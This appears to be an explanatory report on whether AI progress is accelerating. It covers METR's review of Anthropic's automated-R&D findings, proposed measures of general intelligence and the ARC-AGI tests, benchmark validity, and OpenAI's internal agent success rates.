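METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, examines a separate early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

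### What AI contributes to AI research

At Anthropic, AI mostly works as an assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, and can find its own way to solve a loosely described engineering problem. It is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Employees told METR that most of the speed-up came from assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

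Staff give much higher estimates of their own speedup. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company as much.

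METR had good reasons to distrust such answers. In May 2026 it published a survey in which people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR (2026) notes that its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research showing that people overestimate how much AI helps them. That same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions.

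Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which could well be wrong because AI agents can easily write long programs. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

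### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even large gains in researchers' productivity speed up overall progress by less, because better methods are only one source of progress and finding them takes more than researchers' labour. *My picture of the present in AI*, written when AI's effects were smaller, estimated that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

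Cotra makes the calculation in reverse. She asks how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace. Capability grows through larger training runs and through better methods, which Anthropic has sometimes called "compute multipliers". Suppose better methods used to supply two thirds of progress and larger runs supplied one third. If the growth of training runs stays the same and total progress doubles, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast:

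1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, four times the labour only doubles the rate of discovery. To increase the rate 2.5 times, researchers must do 2.5², or about 6, times as much work. Assuming that AI causes the whole speed-up, the same calculation gives these figures for the rest of METR's plausible range.

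| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of improvement in methods | Necessary speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 times |

Cotra herself estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require a gain of about four to nine times. She raises this to around ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. The match adds little support because both numbers are so uncertain. Kwa's figure of more than two times would be enough only for an overall speed-up near the bottom of METR's range, but it describes an earlier period and covers only coding agents.

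### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating without any further increase in human effort. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose researchers need 12 months to double the efficiency of their methods, and each doubling makes the next one 50% harder. If each doubling also makes researchers twice as fast, progress accelerates, with the next doubling taking 9 months and the one after that less than 7. If it makes them only 25% faster, progress slows even though AI is still speeding up research, with the next doubling taking more than 14 months and the one after that more than 17.

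In Cotra's account, once the pace of progress has doubled, AI has to help more and more just to sustain it, because the human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate while the easy ideas run out faster. If AI's help grows faster still, progress accelerates further. A measured doubling of the pace does not show which of these is happening. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of further acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. It is naive because it assumes that each improvement will keep leading to a larger one.

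A shortage of compute could stop this cycle. AI agents can supply far more labour, but under Cotra's formula a hundred times as much labour raises the rate of discovery only tenfold if experiment compute stays fixed. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, compute will limit progress sooner. METR saw no evidence that ideas, compute or data would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months. However, it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and said it was not confident in its assessment. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that assessment.

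### Open problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems offer evidence that does not depend on an index. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has solved, and mathematicians judged many of these questions difficult long before AI systems attempted them. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. In October it published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that those without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on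 20 November.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed over about six weeks with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If he was right, mathematicians would understand much more about how prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge wrote the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The remaining danger with such a proof is that it may be valid but prove something slightly different from the intended statement. Before the checks, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard raised this concern and put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

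On 21 November the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled, the statement matched the original hypothesis and the proof used no additional unproven assumptions. Several independently written programs accepted the proof, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error. The certificate doesn't cover the more general version of the hypothesis that Alpöge also claims, although Techno-Science says the proof extends to it.

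The proof is therefore very probably correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it, and Alpöge himself says he does not follow all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award him its $1 million prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

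These results are strong evidence of how far the best systems have come in mathematics. They also weaken the suspicion that high scores on tests such as FrontierMath come mainly from flaws in the tests. But a proof shows a system's ability on one date, so it can't show by itself that improvement has sped up. Even if models improve steadily, they will solve none of the problems on a very hard list for years, then several within months once they reach the necessary level. Scores on hard benchmarks likewise stay near zero before they climb.

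Alpöge also contributed by directing the project towards a promising approach before Claude overtook him. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released an incomplete draft of a different proof on the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. If his proof holds up, the problem may have been closer to a solution than its reputation suggested.

Mathematics is also among the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. To use open problems to measure the pace of AI progress, researchers would need to fix a list in advance and record every attempt, including failures. The 2026 announcements instead cover problems that mathematicians and companies chose to work on, and mostly the ones they solved.

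## The case that general intelligence cannot yet be measured

A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but planned weddings badly would be hard to place on a single scale of intelligence. Gregory Lewis and others see this as a problem for anyone who claims to know how fast AI is progressing. The indexes and time horizons used in this debate track general capability, meaning performance across many kinds of task. Nobody has shown that this is the same as general intelligence, and there is no accepted measure of general intelligence to compare it with. On this view, the speed of progress towards general intelligence is unknown.

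Researchers have proposed several measures of general intelligence. A measure would have to work on real systems and keep the same meaning from year to year to settle whether AI progress is slowing.

### Performance in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is whatever supplies them, such as a game of chess or a machine that pays out for guessing how coins will land. Their formula is:

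Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ is its intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth.

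There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter had to weight them. They gave more weight to simpler ones to favour agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58.

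The definition gives sensible results in some cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails in all the others. It therefore scores below a crude program that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

However, nobody can calculate these scores. Finding K requires knowing that no shorter program gives the same result, but there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left the test to later work. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test by generating random programs in a very small programming language, using each as an environment and discarding those that ran too long.

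The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. These add little to the length of a long program, but each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so 50 extra bits divide it by about a million billion. Legg and Veness acknowledged that no language is the natural choice and that the choice can change the results significantly.

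Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any strategy a computer can follow, however stupid, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some language for describing environments. Such a language gives a very short description to an environment that provides no further reward once the agent departs from that strategy. AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score under one language, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another.

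The weighting has critics too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's performance in them barely affects its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for combining them. Nobody knows how people would score, either. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would do much better than some learning algorithms. Even a computable version of the scale might therefore be of little use for judging how far AI is from human level.

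### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued against measuring intelligence on an absolute scale. In his view, human intelligence is specialised, since people navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He therefore wanted to compare AI with people on tasks that people can do.

He also separated intelligence from skill. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, and this shows little about how the system would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. For a single task, the core of his formula is:

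skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution must go beyond the simplest one that fits the training examples, and is zero if the simplest one is good enough. The full formula averages over different ways of teaching the system and over all tasks in a chosen range, giving more weight to tasks that people value.

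Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The first starts with priors of 0.2 and needs 0.6 of experience, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.5. The second starts with priors of 0.5 and learns slowly, so it needs 1.1 of experience and its ratio is 0.25. By this measure, the second system is half as intelligent as the first on this task, although both would get the same mark on an ordinary test.

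Language models would have a very large denominator in Chollet's formula. Margondai and colleagues note that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on roughly a thousand to ten thousand times as many. But the formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. Even a rough estimate would require a full account of a model's training data, which the leading companies don't publish. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions Chollet's definition itself, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that it is all there is to intelligence.

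### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving the puzzle requires only basic ideas about objects, shapes and numbers. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests.

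Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have followed a different pattern from those on most benchmarks. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, scores on MMLU rose by more than 40 points. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o still scored only about 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 contest had reached about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation.

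Someone who accepts Chollet's definition could conclude that language models made almost no progress towards general intelligence for four years and then a great deal within months. The test's difficulty may explain part of this pattern, as with other hard benchmarks. The foundation offers another explanation, which is that models without reasoning could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and that reasoning models were the first that could adapt to an unfamiliar puzzle.

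ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used puzzles with several interacting rules, which take people about five minutes each. Margondai and colleagues report that frontier models scored under 5% at first. In February 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%.

The foundation believes that some of this improvement came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not the developers intended it. It keeps the official test puzzles private, so a model cannot simply memorise them. But a developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours, referring to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. In Chollet's terms, the model's priors had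 probably grown, and the test could not measure them.

Accuracy also does not measure efficiency, which is the basis of Chollet's definition of intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but receives no instructions, so it has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people take, so a system that tries everything does badly. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1% in March.

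### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published two results for it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to keep earlier work available. This kind of memory mattered more than long reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

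There is a good case for Astra's higher score, 99.9%, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago and doesn't have to start each move from written notes alone. The lower score, 62.7%, is better for comparing companies because every model is tested with the same harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the effect of preserved reasoning and condensed conversations on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW points out, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

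The 62.7% score therefore measures the model in a fixed setup, while the 99.9% score measures the model together with a harness, which is software designed to suit it. Chollet defined the intelligence of a "system" but did not specify what counts as part of an AI system. If the harness counts, better software can raise the system's measured intelligence by 37 points without any change to the neural network. If it doesn't, the score describes a product that no customer would choose to use.

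By the foundation's criterion, Astra has come very close to beating the test. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the foundation describes this as effectively human parity in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. But the score counts only moves in the game, not the reasoning steps and calls to other software between moves, or anything the model learned in training. Astra is therefore efficient with actions, which is one part of what Chollet wanted to measure.

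*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also argues that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The three tests do not form a single scale either, so nobody can say whether the gain on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 represented more progress than the gain on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. The foundation has replaced each test as models improved, and it describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that calls for new versions.

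### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and about 30 colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. An AI system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, which are added to give a total score. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the classification behind many modern intelligence tests.

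| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 reads and writes as well as an educated adult but, like GPT-4, scores zero for storing new memories, because a released model does not keep learning as it is used.

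Hendrycks and his colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. That choice is reasonable, but no theory of intelligence requires it, and it affects how much progress there appears to be. Applying other rules to the scores in the table gives these results.

| Rule for combining the abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% | 30 points |
| The three memory abilities count as one | 29% | 65% | 36 points |
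| The three memory abilities make up half the total | 25% | 48% | 23 points |
| Only reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 33% | 90% | 57 points |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) | 0% | 0% | none |

The last rule suits someone who thinks a mind is only as general as its weakest ability allows. By that standard, GPT-5 showed no measurable progress over GPT-4, because neither could store long-term memories.

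Extending the equal-weight trend is no more reliable. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so the total rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029. But GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so further progress in those abilities, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026, cannot raise the total. Future gains have to come from the other abilities, three of which did not improve between the two models.

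### Levels instead of a score

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by performance and, separately, by whether they are narrow or general, instead of giving them a single number. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the top 10% of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" reaches the top 1%, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT, as of 2023, as emerging AGI, the lowest general level.

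The scheme makes it harder to mistake excellence at one task for breadth. But to place a general system within it, someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how many the system must pass, and Morris and colleagues left building such a test to others. The result depends heavily on how demanding these choices are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

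Levels are also too coarse to measure the pace of progress. A system can improve for years without reaching the next level, and the step from the median to the top 10% may not represent the same amount of progress as the step from the top 10% to the top 1%.

### Is there one thing to measure?

All these proposals assume that intelligence is unified enough to be measured. In people, the evidence for this is the g factor. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later studies found the same pattern across almost all mental tests.

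Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining many correlations with a few underlying quantities. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the strongest common component accounts for 46% of the variation in scores, since (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.46. That is a typical figure for human intelligence tests. Psychologists call the common factor g, and it helps predict results at school and work. They still disagree about whether it reflects a single property of the brain or many abilities that develop together.

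Language models show a similar and usually stronger pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor and positive correlations between all the tests. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that one component explained about 80% of the variation between models on common benchmarks. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

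A strong common factor in test scores doesn't show that models have a common ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, language models range from small ones that run on a phone to the largest that companies can afford to train, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on different tests could correlate even without a common ability.

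Suppose ten tests measure ten unrelated abilities, each of which improves with training compute. In a sample of very different models, compute might cause four times as much variation in each score as the separate ability does. Any two tests would then correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and a common factor would account for 82% of the variation. In a sample of similar models, compute might cause only a quarter as much variation as the separate ability. The correlation would then be 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the factor would account for 28%, even though the abilities are equally unrelated in both samples.

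The studies of real models fit this explanation. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general-factor scores, and Ruan and colleagues found that their main component rose smoothly with compute within each family of models. Models also learn from much the same public text, and many on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals. A shared ability is still possible, because more compute could raise scores by improving one general skill. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need many models that differ in design and training data but were trained with about the same compute.

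Even a real common factor need not be universal. Chollet compares g with physical fitness. Results in sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would probably correlate, and a statistician could extract a fitness factor from them, but the fittest person alive couldn't survive on Venus. A common factor also wouldn't settle how fast AI is improving. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Psychologists still disagree about how far this reflected a rise in intelligence, even though they had far better tests than AI researchers have.

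### What benchmark scores leave out

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. A reasoning test written in long, difficult sentences, for example, also measures reading. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition at all, and only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. The scores still carry some information, but a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark may have several explanations, and the designers often did not check which was right.

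One of these explanations is contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into the training data. Margondai and colleagues describe a check on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects. Models given only the description of a bug could name the file that contained it far more often in the benchmark's projects than in others, which suggests that they remembered the code.

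Contamination doesn't fully explain high test scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular older test. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many frontier models did about as well on both sets.

Developers can also adapt a model to a test without seeing its questions. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI cites research showing that extra training data from Arena improves results on tests built from it, so a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to what its voters like. Human examiners know the same problem from coaching. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, name contamination and this kind of optimisation among the reasons why benchmarks lose their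 value so quickly. (Language models wrote the first draft of their RAND report, which the researchers then checked and revised.)

A high score on one difficult test is a much less reliable sign of competence at easier ones in AI systems than in people. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Stanford HAI reports that the best model on a clock-reading test was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Margondai and colleagues report that models were also badly overconfident in the first results on Humanity's Last Exam, with errors in their stated confidence of more than 70 percentage points.

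In *ARC-AGI-3*, written in the spring of 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation attributes this unevenness to the fact that reasoning models do well wherever they have enough knowledge of a field and a program can check their answers in training. Human reasoning, it argues, does not depend on knowledge in this way. Astra's later success on games that require almost no knowledge weakens the claim, though how much depends on whether Astra was trained on similar games.

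### An index need not measure intelligence

Defenders of combined scores can accept most of these criticisms. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and haircuts, and it is useful even though there is no underlying substance called "price". An index of AI capability could also be useful if it predicts something people care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes this position and asks whether its single number is informative.

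Combining benchmarks into a single ability estimate adds information, within limits. The estimate accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but this is a fairly easy test because the researchers used the same scores to make the estimate. METR's time horizons provide a harder test because the researchers did not use them in the estimate. Single benchmarks with enough data for a comparison typically explain about 62% of the variation in the logarithms of those horizons, while the combined estimate explains 85%.

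The agreement supports using the index to judge progress on tasks that a program can score, but it provides little evidence about abilities that neither method tests, such as learning from months of experience in a job. If a company built a model that could learn this way, the index might hardly move, although many people would consider it the most important advance in years.

Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. People used thermometers long before anyone had a theory of temperature. Different thermometers gave the same answer about which of two things was hotter, but not about how fast something was warming. If an alcohol thermometer and a mercury one are both set to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol one reads about 22, 44 and 70 when the mercury one reads 25, 50 and 75. So when water warms and the mercury reading rises steadily, the rise in the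 alcohol reading speeds up. Physicists resolved the conflict in the 19th century with a theory that defined temperature independently of any liquid.

AI researchers are in roughly the earlier position. They can say with confidence that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, because it scores higher on nearly every test. But different measures give different answers about whether general intelligence rose faster after 2024 than before, and researchers have no theory for deciding which measure to trust.

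A shared definition would remove some of the confusion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two people who accept both forecasts can therefore seem to disagree by 69 years about when "AGI" will arrive because they define it differently. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training still disagree substantially when they use the same definition and look at the same data.

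## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

An employer deciding whether to give work to an AI system needs evidence that it can do the job, not a definition of general intelligence. Most of that evidence comes from benchmarks, whose designers usually need tasks that a program can score. These tasks come with full instructions and a clear right answer, while a real assignment may be a vague request from a colleague who isn't sure what they want. If models improve faster on clearly specified tasks than on vague ones, benchmarks overstate useful progress by more each year. The opposing view is that performance on real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point. There was little data to decide between these views until 2026, when AI companies began to publish how often agents succeed at tasks the companies' own researchers give them.

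### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released its first figures in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*. Its researchers delegate work to coding agents throughout the day. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

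In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differ greatly by kind of work. The table adds figures from the same post, as reported by TechRadar in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and by the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

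| Work delegated to agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

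Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced at the end of September, though only for a single period. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled may therefore not apply to Google.

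### Minutes or hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He thinks these figures discredit the best-known forecasts.

Naam then calculates what benchmarks would have predicted, using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's index. The predictions are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is more than 100 times too high. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts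 implied.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. METR's formula needs success rates at two task lengths. The midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, can serve as those lengths. Fitting the formula to these two points gives the following lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
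| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure agrees with Naam's, but partly by luck. The calculation extends the curve far below the lengths it was fitted to, and it leaves out an adjustment that Naam made. The 50% figures are more reliable than the 80% figures, either of which could also shift by several minutes because of rounding in the published percentages.

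The pace differs greatly between the two rows. At 50% success, the length doubled about every five months, faster than METR's trend since 2019. At 80%, it would take about a year and a half to double. OpenAI says its own version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule, that should have multiplied the 80% length by about 3.8 over these seven months. Naam is therefore right that success on real tasks has grown more slowly than benchmarks would predict, but how much more slowly depends on the success rate chosen.

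Part of the gap also comes from extrapolation. According to Naam, METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. He gets the 33-fold gap only by extending METR's trend to newer models, which METR's suite could no longer measure well.

The two kinds of data also measure time differently. METR times people who have general professional skills but are new to the problem. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experts, 16 minutes of their time could equal more than two and a half hours of an outsider's. Applying the full factor of ten would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold, or less than two doublings. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, and OpenAI's figures are a classifier's guesses at how long tasks would take,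 whereas METR's come from timing people.

Unclear requests matter most at high success rates. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, this shortens the task length at 80% success by almost two thirds, but the length at 50% by less than a third. Somebody has usually completed METR's tasks before a model attempts them, so impossible requests should be rarer there. Naam found that allowing for the problem doesn't change his overall conclusions much, which is plausible for a gap this large. Still, slow growth at 80% may partly reflect impossible requests as well as ability.

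OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If half of a team's requests are for monitoring training runs and half are for writing the code that runs finished models, the rates in the table give an overall success rate of 52%. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the requests, the overall rate rises to 65%, although the agents are no better. The overall rate can also fall while agents improve. If they improved from 79% to 85% at monitoring and from 25% to 40% at the code, but people then trusted them with three times as much code as monitoring, overall success would slip to 51%. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the figures are more likely to understate improvement than to exaggerate it.

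### How often an agent must succeed

An agent that fails half the time can still save work if people can check the result quickly. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, where a failed attempt is worthless, delegating saves an average of 68 minutes if checking takes 15 minutes, but wastes seven if checking takes 90. Researchers at OpenAI say that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so checking is often slow. This supports Naam's stricter standard, at least for work whose faults are hard to see.

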